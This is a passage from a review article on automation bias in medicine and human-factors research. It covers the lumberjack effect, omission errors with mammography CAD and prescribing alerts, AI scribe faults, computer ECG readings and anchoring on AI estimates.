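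After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Nobody had an aid in the first or last block, so the last block simulated a complete breakdown of the aid. In the three blocks between, the aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then misdiagnosed the next one. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses, which they could do by clicking on the system's readings to see each one for ten seconds.

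All the aids helped while they were right. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for students without one. The action group kept the oxygen within range best, because its aid did that work. Its members also ordered the right repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. Since all three groups saw the same diagnoses, students seem to have accepted a diagnosis more quickly when the aid was going to do the rest of the work.

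Without the aids in the last block, none of the groups had become worse at diagnosing faults. The only loss was in controlling the oxygen by hand, which the action group did slightly worse than in the first block, while the diagnosis and recommendation groups did it much better. The loss therefore appeared when the aid carried out actions, one step after the analysis-decision boundary. The effect was weak, and the researchers found it by comparing the action group with the other two groups combined.

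Lack of practice explains this result at least as well as lost situation awareness. The action group had gone two hours without controlling the oxygen by hand, while the other groups had controlled it by hand at every fault. Similarly, a nurse whose pump adjusts norepinephrine automatically may become slower at adjusting it by hand while still understanding the patient's condition.

The wrong diagnosis produced a different pattern:

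| Group | Students with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Recommendation | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Action | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis far more often (18 of 42, or 43%) than students without one (1 of 14, or 7%). Error rates did not differ significantly between the three aided groups, whose aids did different things after the diagnosis, and the group with the most automation made the fewest errors of the three. With only 14 students per group, the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect of automation stage, but it does not support the idea that wrong advice misleads more people when the tool also recommends or acts.

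The action group checked less thoroughly when the fault was complex. Checking some diagnoses meant trying out control actions as well as opening readings, and students in this group tended to skip the control actions. But skipped checks explain fewer than half of the commission errors, because 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake had slowed down over the contradictory readings, while those who missed it had spent no longer on them than usual.

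Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment, in which 88 students all used the aid that carried out the actions. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been far too low.

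The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and it makes verification harder to measure in hospitals. An electronic record can log that a doctor opened the haemoglobin result before accepting a sepsis score, but not whether the doctor took in the number.

In the second experiment, students were also less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the tool make one. Of the 44 students who were shown a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had previously seen only correct diagnoses.

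### Wrong advice on either side of the boundary

Two of the other experiments at the boundary, both summarised by Manzey and colleagues, tested wrong advice and support the lumberjack effect more than the Berlin results do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had pilots deal with ice on the aircraft in a simulator. One aid showed only whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, while the other also recommended a response. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better with either one when its information was right and worse when it was wrong. The difference in performance between right and wrong information was larger with the aid that recommended a response, although part of that could be because it helped more when it was right.

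In a simulated military command task, Rovira and colleagues (2007) compared an aid that only supplied information with three that supported the decision to different degrees. Wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than when they worked unaided, and accuracy fell most when the aid picked out a single best option. A doctor shown three suitable antibiotics has to compare them, while a doctor shown only one can simply agree. The result may therefore depend as much on the level of automation as on its stage.

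These two experiments included wrong advice, which is more relevant to automation bias than a breakdown is, but neither the figure of −.90 nor the average for situation awareness includes those results. The published table lists a benefit in routine work for both experiments but no value for any disadvantage after a failure.

An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) shows how a design detail can reverse the expected pattern. It used an earlier version of the life-support task and compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. People with the more automated aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and did better after a complete breakdown. However, they had a fixed period in which to check and veto, so their time pressure differed from the other group's. In Manzey's experiment, the students could approve the actions as fast as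 they liked, and those with the most automation approved them fastest.

### The nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on professionals doing realistic work. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computerised procedure system helped them test the reactor's pressure relief valves, with four degrees of automation from none to high. In every scenario, one relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the leak. The problem came back twice, after a further disturbance and after an automatic reactor shutdown.

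The crews handled the stuck valve no worse with more automation, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning had seen similar results in an earlier experiment with automated procedures in another nuclear simulator, which they describe in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect participants' workload, situation awareness or handling of failures. The experiment was a weak test because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

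In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the failure in the control room study was in a valve, not in the automation. A working procedure system could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one could help more. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the system itself to disappear, recommend a wrong step or leave out a warning. They added that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures.

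This is a strong objection. A hospital could run a similar test by having software guide a team through a transfusion and then blocking the patient's drip. If the team coped well, the hospital would learn that the software had not made the team worse at dealing with a blocked drip, but not what the team would do if the software recommended the wrong blood.

It is not always easy to tell a failed tool from a failure somewhere else, though. The stuck valve also stopped the automated procedure, which could not continue while the valve was open. Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that researchers should study failures in which an automated system does what its designers intended but receives bad information from its surroundings. A self-adjusting pump that raises the dose because its pressure sensor has slipped is working as designed, but the nurse still has to notice the problem and take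 over.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, the operators had rated the importance of various readings, and the researchers had compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a doctor may know that haemoglobin is important after surgery but not know that this patient's has fallen. The finding that awareness rose with automation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

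The operators' opinions did fit the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported more difficulty working with the system and felt less involved in the task. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. But the operators felt less involved without performing measurably worse, and people may dislike a system simply because it is new to them.

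Finally, Wickens and colleagues doubted that eight crews were enough to detect an effect. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion. They had reanalysed the results with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect. They still found none on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). The reanalysis addresses the concern about sample size, but it cannot show what happens when the automation itself gives wrong advice.

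### How much of the argument holds up

Laboratory experiments support the routine benefit well, and they give some support to the idea that people lose manual skill when a tool acts for them. Besides the Berlin result, Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 planning experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which participants made slower decisions after losing their decision aid. The slowdown was greatest for those whose aid had selected an option and carried it out once they agreed.

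The evidence for a sharp loss at the analysis-decision boundary is much weaker. The evidence on breakdowns comes from two experiments by the same team, and in the 2012 experiment the loss appeared at a later step. The icing and command experiments suggest that wrong recommendations mislead people more than wrong assessments do, but the life-support experiment found no such difference. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work. They illustrate it with surgical navigation, but clinical evidence has to come from studies of navigated surgery and of treatment recommendations.

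Onnasch and colleagues advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern. That advice supports having nurses occasionally adjust norepinephrine manually, so they can still do it when a pump fails. It doesn't show that doctors will catch more wrong diagnoses if the software stops short of recommending a treatment.

Even if the lumberjack effect were proven, the less automated tool would not always be better. Suppose doctors treat 88% of patients correctly when a diagnostic program is right and 65% when it is wrong. With a program that also recommends treatment, the figures are 94% and 50%. Adding recommendations therefore raises the share of patients treated correctly by 6 percentage points when the program is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong. If the two programs are right equally often, doctors treat more patients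 correctly with recommendations as long as the program is right in more than 15/21, or about 71%, of cases. If a mistake after wrong advice does ten times as much harm as one after right advice, recommendations reduce overall harm only if the program is right in more than 150/156, or about 96%, of cases.

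## Alerts, prompts and summaries: automated information acquisition

Tools that automate information acquisition direct clinicians' attention or select the information they see. The main risk is omission errors, in which clinicians miss something because the tool did not flag or include it. If software marks a harmless spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can dismiss it within seconds, but if it leaves a cancer unmarked, nothing on the screen prompts a second look. The same is true when a prescribing system gives no warning or a summary leaves out an allergy.

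Clinicians also have good reason to be reassured when a tool flags nothing. Suppose that six in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and that a program puts no marks on a tenth of the mammograms with cancer and a quarter of the normal ones. About 249 of the 1,000 mammograms will have no marks, and on average 0.6 of those will contain a cancer. An unmarked mammogram then has a 0.24% chance of containing cancer, compared with 0.6% for mammograms in general, so a radiologist is right to be less suspicious of it. But a radiologist who also searches it less carefully is more likely to miss a cancer that the program has already missed.

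### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In a British trial, 50 mammogram readers each judged 180 cases with and without ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas but did not classify them. The marks made no significant difference on average. However, the program left only about 16 cancers unmarked, too few to show how readers responded to its failures.

In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 mammogram readers 60 cases processed by a computer-aided detection (CAD) program. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the program had missed 20 of those cancers, either by making no marks or by marking only the wrong places. With the program's output, the readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers showed them without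 marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| Cancers | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest where the program had made no marks, but some of it may come from differences between the readers. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with marks also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the program should have helped them. That difference was not statistically significant, but these readers may have been weaker or more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting nine points from the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers gives a rough estimate of 16 points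 for the harm from missing marks. The researchers also concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% and 54%, based on only five cancers.

The program missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with about a third in the trial, but some readers did not notice how badly it was doing. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the proportion missed had stayed the same, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

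Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways in which missing marks could mislead. Readers may have stopped searching too soon, or they may have seen the abnormality and decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. The second possibility matters because the researchers had told readers to examine the films before looking at the marks, which protects the search but does not stop readers from changing their minds afterwards.

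In a more recent eye-tracking study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI program. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also paused on the image slightly less often, at 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it.

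On 14 cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, however, readers correctly gave the all-clear more often with the marks (39%) than without them (21%). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists are sensibly sceptical of false alarms. Another possible explanation is that the readers, who all did the unaided round first, had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. That would have raised their score on the false alarms and lowered it on the missed cancers.

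Marks on an image are supposed to redirect attention. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. That helps when the cancer is in a flagged area, so the overall effect depends heavily on how often the flagged areas include the cancer.

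The results from screening programmes differ. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that Fenton and colleagues found mammogram reading became less accurate at population scale with an earlier generation of prompting software. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI-supported reading, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. The rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. This rate should have been higher with AI if AI had caused many additional misses. The trial does not rule out omission errors, but it suggests that AI prevented at least roughly as many missed cancers as it caused.

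### Stronger and weaker readers

An average can also hide differences between readers. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original British trial, in which each reader had judged every case with and without computer aid. They scored each reader's unaided work as sensitivity plus specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled) minus one, so a perfect reader scores 1 and a reader who recalls women at random scores 0. They rated the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it unaided.

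With the program's marks, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six strongest readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). Unaided, these six had caught 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others. With the marks they caught about 26%, so they lost their advantage. The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

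A small gain for many readers can outweigh a large loss for a few, since the gain adds about 32 correct recalls across 1,980 readings and the loss removes about 13 across 90. The loss could matter more, though, to a hospital that gives its hardest cases to its best readers.

The finding about strong readers is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after looking at the results, and only six readers fell into the top group. They also selected those six using the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so readers who had a good unaided session by chance would rank near the top and then seem to get worse with the marks. The researchers thought this probably had little effect on the result, because readers' overall scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught. But when they divided the cancers by whether the program had marked them correctly,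 the strong readers' decline was no longer significant for either set of cancers. The analysis therefore gives a reason to report results by reader skill and case difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that missing marks in particular mislead experts.

### Missing warnings and false ones

Lyell and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in one prescribing experiment. Each of 120 medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, prescribed for nine written cases on a simulated system. Every case included one medicine that would have been dangerous for the patient. In three cases the software warned about it. In three others the software gave no warnings, and the students knew it was not checking. In the remaining three, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly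 accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check the alerts against the built-in drug reference.

| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts raised students' omission errors by 25 to 33 percentage points and their commission errors by 52 to 66 points, compared with no alerts. These ranges cover cases of different complexity, with and without interruptions by the researchers, and neither factor significantly changed the amount of automation bias.

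Missing and false warnings misled students to a similar degree, relative to how they performed unaided. Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous medicines unaided and 22.2% with wrong alerts, a loss of 56% of their correct catches. They prescribed 92.6% of the safe medicines unaided and 35.7% after a false warning, a loss of 61%. Commission errors rose more than omission errors, but students already missed half of the dangerous medicines without alerts, so their omission rate had less room to rise.

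The alerts directed attention and also automated some of the analysis, because each one named the type of error and gave details. A student who left out a safe medicine was accepting the software's assessment of the order, while a student who missed a dangerous one had received no assessment.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a missing alert, because every missing alert came with a false one. A student who removed the wrongly flagged medicine may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The software was also wrong in half of the cases it checked, and only seven of the 120 students had previous training in electronic prescribing. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often missing alerts mislead experienced doctors.

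### Why clinicians override alerts and still trust silence

Goddard's observation that clinicians routinely ignore or disable alarms seems to conflict with these results. Even Lyell's students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of the cases that had them, although all of these alerts concerned serious problems. As reasons, the students often repeated why the patient was taking the medicine ("vomiting") or noted that it was a regular prescription ("patient usual dose"), neither of which made the medicine safe.

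Overriding an alert is under-reliance only if the alert would have improved the decision, and many alerts would not. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an evaluation of a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals, in which only 12% of the alerts were correct. Dismissing such alerts without looking is understandable but dangerous, because a doctor who dismissed 100 of them would ignore about 12 patients with sepsis.

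A doctor who ignores warnings can still rely on their absence. When software warns about a large share of orders, each warning carries little information, but the absence of a warning can seem like strong evidence that an order is safe. Alberdi and colleagues made a similar point about mammography. ImageChecker placed about two marks on each case in an earlier evaluation, so the absence of a mark may often have been more informative to readers than a mark. A high override rate is therefore not evidence that a hospital is free of automation bias.

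Raising the alert threshold spares doctors needless warnings, but it also increases the number of dangerous orders that go through without one. If doctors come to trust the system more because its warnings are usually right, they may check orders less when no warning appears.

### Notes and summaries written by AI

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Similar software summarises a hospital stay from the patient's record. Both select what later readers will see. A doctor makes an omission error by signing a draft without noticing that a penicillin allergy is missing, and a commission error by signing one that contains an invented finding. The number of faults in drafts measures the quality of the software, so a study of automation bias must also count how many faults doctors let through.

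Most researchers have counted faults in the notes that scribes produce. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI reviewers to check the resulting 565 notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31% of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls included a physical examination. In one of these calls the doctor said that an examination was not possible, but the note described the patient's rash under the physical examination heading.

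Omissions made up 23% of the failures in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The standard of review could explain much of that difference. When Fox and colleagues gave the AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, it confirmed 79% of suspected errors rather than 9%. They also cite work by Asgari and colleagues that found inventions in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. These rates do not show directly which fault is more common, because the first is a share of the note and the second is a share of the conversation.

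Doctors who use these tools report omissions too. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. Stanford physicians reviewed 100 AI summaries of hospital stays and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented information in 2%, according to Stanford Report (2026). These figures include only the faults the physicians noticed, so they cannot show how many the physicians missed.

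*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that reviewers are less likely to notice missing information than visible mistakes, but does not measure this. Omissions are probably easier to notice for a reader who took part in the conversation. A doctor checking a scribe's note may remember that the patient mentioned an allergy, but a doctor reading a summary of someone else's patient would have to open the full record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

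Doctors who check an AI scribe's draft against their memory of a visit can miss an interpreter's errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two scribes on simulated visits in which interpreters made mistakes. Interpreters left something out nine times, and the omission reached the note six times with one scribe and seven with the other. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language would not have understood the missing statement, so comparing the draft with memory would not reveal the omission.

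The most direct measurement of what doctors catch comes from a slightly different task, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 drafts (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each of the four, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the problem adequately (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Some therefore changed a draft but left the fault in it, so the amount of editing, which software vendors can easily collect data on, is a poor measure of how well doctors check. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

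Biro's experiment shows that doctors let many errors through, but it did not test them working unaided. Doctors' own writing also contains errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies or inventions in AI-written summaries and 12 in summaries written by other clinicians.

A study at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, compared AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays with physicians' own. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, while the senior physicians who reviewed the results flagged more inaccuracies in them, according to Becker's in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* reports that the AI drafts were at least as complete as the physicians' summaries but contained more fabricated information. Accepting fabrications may have been a bigger problem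 here than overlooking omissions. The usual pattern of errors at this stage may not hold for software that writes prose, because it can add false information as well as leave out true information.

Checking the output of these tools can also use up the effort they are meant to save. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. If an AI scribe saves a doctor five minutes per patient, but comparing the note thoroughly with the recording takes six, a doctor who checks every note properly would spend a minute more per patient than without the scribe.

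### When the prompts are switched off

Long use of prompts could also change how clinicians work without them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI to mark possible polyps. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises these results.

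The AI was off in all 1,443 procedures behind this result, so the endoscopists had no output to follow and could not be reassured by an absence of marks. The result therefore does not measure automation bias, and is closer to findings from human factors experiments in which the automation breaks down.

The fall also does not prove that the endoscopists lost skill. They may have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but searched less persistently without a program to prompt them. The patients may have differed too, because they were not randomly assigned to colonoscopy with or without AI once it was available. Adjusting for other recorded factors did not remove the association, but this cannot account for unrecorded reasons for leaving the AI off. Seasonal variation and other changes at the centres are also possible explanations.

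Even if the fall is real, AI could still increase the number of adenomas found overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cites two randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If a hospital gained 14.4 or 8.8 percentage points whenever the AI was on and lost six whenever it was off, its overall detection rate would rise if it used AI in more than about 29% or 41% of colonoscopies, respectively. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the trials and the Polish study involved different patients and endoscopists. To separate skill from patient mix, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to several months with or without AI, and then have both groups examine randomly assigned patients with the AI off.

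## Scores and diagnostic readings: automated information analysis

A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, but tools that automate information analysis also supply an interpretation, such as "atrial fibrillation" on an ECG or a 72% probability of sepsis. Because a clinician can adopt a specific wrong interpretation, commission errors are easy to detect. An experimenter can print a false diagnosis above an ECG trace and count the doctors who repeat it. With these tools, even a missed diagnosis can be a commission error, as when a doctor follows a wrong reading of "normal ECG" and sends home a patient with a heart attack.

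The clinician can usually still see the raw data behind the tool's result. An ECG program prints its reading on the same sheet as the trace, so a doctor who can read ECGs can check one against the other. Risk scores are harder to check. A doctor can look up the lactate and blood pressure behind a sepsis score, but can't tell from them whether a risk of 72% is right.

### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

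In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked 30 internal medicine residents to read ten ECGs, some with a computer's reading and some without. The residents got 55.4% of the findings right with the computer's readings and 48.9% without them. Correct readings raised their accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1%. With wrong readings, it fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, although that fall was not statistically significant. If every finding matters equally, a gain of 15 percentage points and a loss of 8.4 mean the readings help overall when more than about 36% of them are right.

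When the residents could see the computer's output, they agreed with its mistakes 67.7% of the time. They reached the same wrong conclusions 34.6% of the time without it, so the computer accounts for only about half of the agreement. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) similarly reports that a single correct diagnosis offered with an ECG raised readers' accuracy, while a single wrong one substantially reduced it. The readers' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

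Two field studies examined how wrong computer readings of ECGs affected patients' treatment. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, rechecked ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) reports a similar check in Swedish primary care that also covered atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

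| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the computer's label | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients with a wrong label | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Wrong labels the physician did not correct | 92 (24%) | 36 (40%) |
| Patients who received inappropriate treatment | 39 | 12 |

The treatments included blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. In the earlier study, 90 patients also had unnecessary tests, and 43 left with a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the computer's mistake. Such a diagnosis can stay in a patient's record and influence doctors who never see the original trace.

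The Swedish physicians let a larger share of the errors through, even though their program was more accurate. That fits the idea that people check a reliable system less, but the physicians, patients and software all differed, and 89 errors is a small number. The more accurate program still left fewer patients with an uncorrected label, 3.6 per 100 compared with 8.5. Improving the program may therefore protect patients more than making physicians a little more vigilant.

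Neither study compared these physicians with others who had no computer reading. Physicians may misread some of the same traces that a program misreads, such as those distorted by a patient's movement. Both studies started from ECGs that the computer had labelled abnormal, so they did not count patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

The mammography experiment described earlier, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared radiologists at three levels of experience:

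| Readers | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested such a system only on those cases would see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary follow-up or biopsies.

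The effect of experience is also hard to interpret without an unaided baseline, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Very experienced readers may have been better at resisting wrong suggestions, or just better at reading the 12 mammograms shown with them. If, unaided, the inexperienced readers would have rated 40% of these mammograms correctly and the very experienced readers 66%, then the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in both groups.

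The researchers scored the BI-RADS category, but a wrong category does not always change a patient's care. Categories 1 and 2, for instance, both mean the radiologist found nothing suspicious. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast imaging residents, instead groups the categories by what they imply for treatment and scores the residents' management plans separately. This distinguishes errors of interpretation from wrong decisions about what to do next.

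A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include an unaided baseline. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) with and without AI. In some scans, the AI flagged harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers gave those scans the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time when they saw the false findings. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

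Because the groups started out almost level, this is better evidence that experience protects readers from wrong suggestions. However, it comes from only 30 readings per group in each condition, and a reader who became slightly more suspicious did not necessarily diagnose an aneurysm. It also covers only false alarms, and experienced mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues were much less successful with cancers the AI missed.

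### Moving part of the way

A tool can cause clinicians to make errors even when they don't accept its answer outright, which is easiest to see when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, almost all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

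These estimates affect treatment because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, below which direct DNA sequencing may miss a mutation. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the threshold.

The AI reduced the mean error of the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, and in only 29 did an expert follow it from the wrong side to the right side. A tool can therefore improve the average estimate and still cause more errors than it corrects at the threshold used for a decision.

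Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. Suppose 15% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, a pathologist would estimate 20% alone, and the AI estimates 40%. Ignoring the constant in the model, the pathologist's final estimate is 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. The pathologist has rejected the AI's figure but still made an error because of it, and the laboratory might then test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that there is no mutation.

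This pull towards a number already seen is called anchoring. It can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better one. Rosbach and colleagues also found anchoring when the AI's estimates were poor, although it was weaker. An expert who can tell that a program is unreliable may still give its number some weight.

Experts switched from right to wrong 19 times both with and without the time limit. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. By the researchers' measure, experts moved 54% of the way towards the AI's estimate with the limit and 48% without it. Those with more experience moved less.

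As in other before-and-after studies, some answers might have changed without the AI. This variation also makes the earlier estimate a less accurate guide to what the expert alone would have thought the second time, so the model may give too little weight to the expert's judgement and too much to the AI's.

Clinicians may also have good reasons for changing an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some radiology residents changed their rating of a mammogram because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, while others did so because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. A count of changed ratings includes both groups. When residents became more or less confident without changing the rating, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

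### Evidence against a wrong reading

One proposed safeguard is to show clinicians an explanation of what a reading is based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

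Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas behind each prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning.

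| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. The harm was clear because the experiment also measured unaided accuracy. But the biased models were not typical of the quality of clinical software, and the clinicians were reading short cases on a screen.

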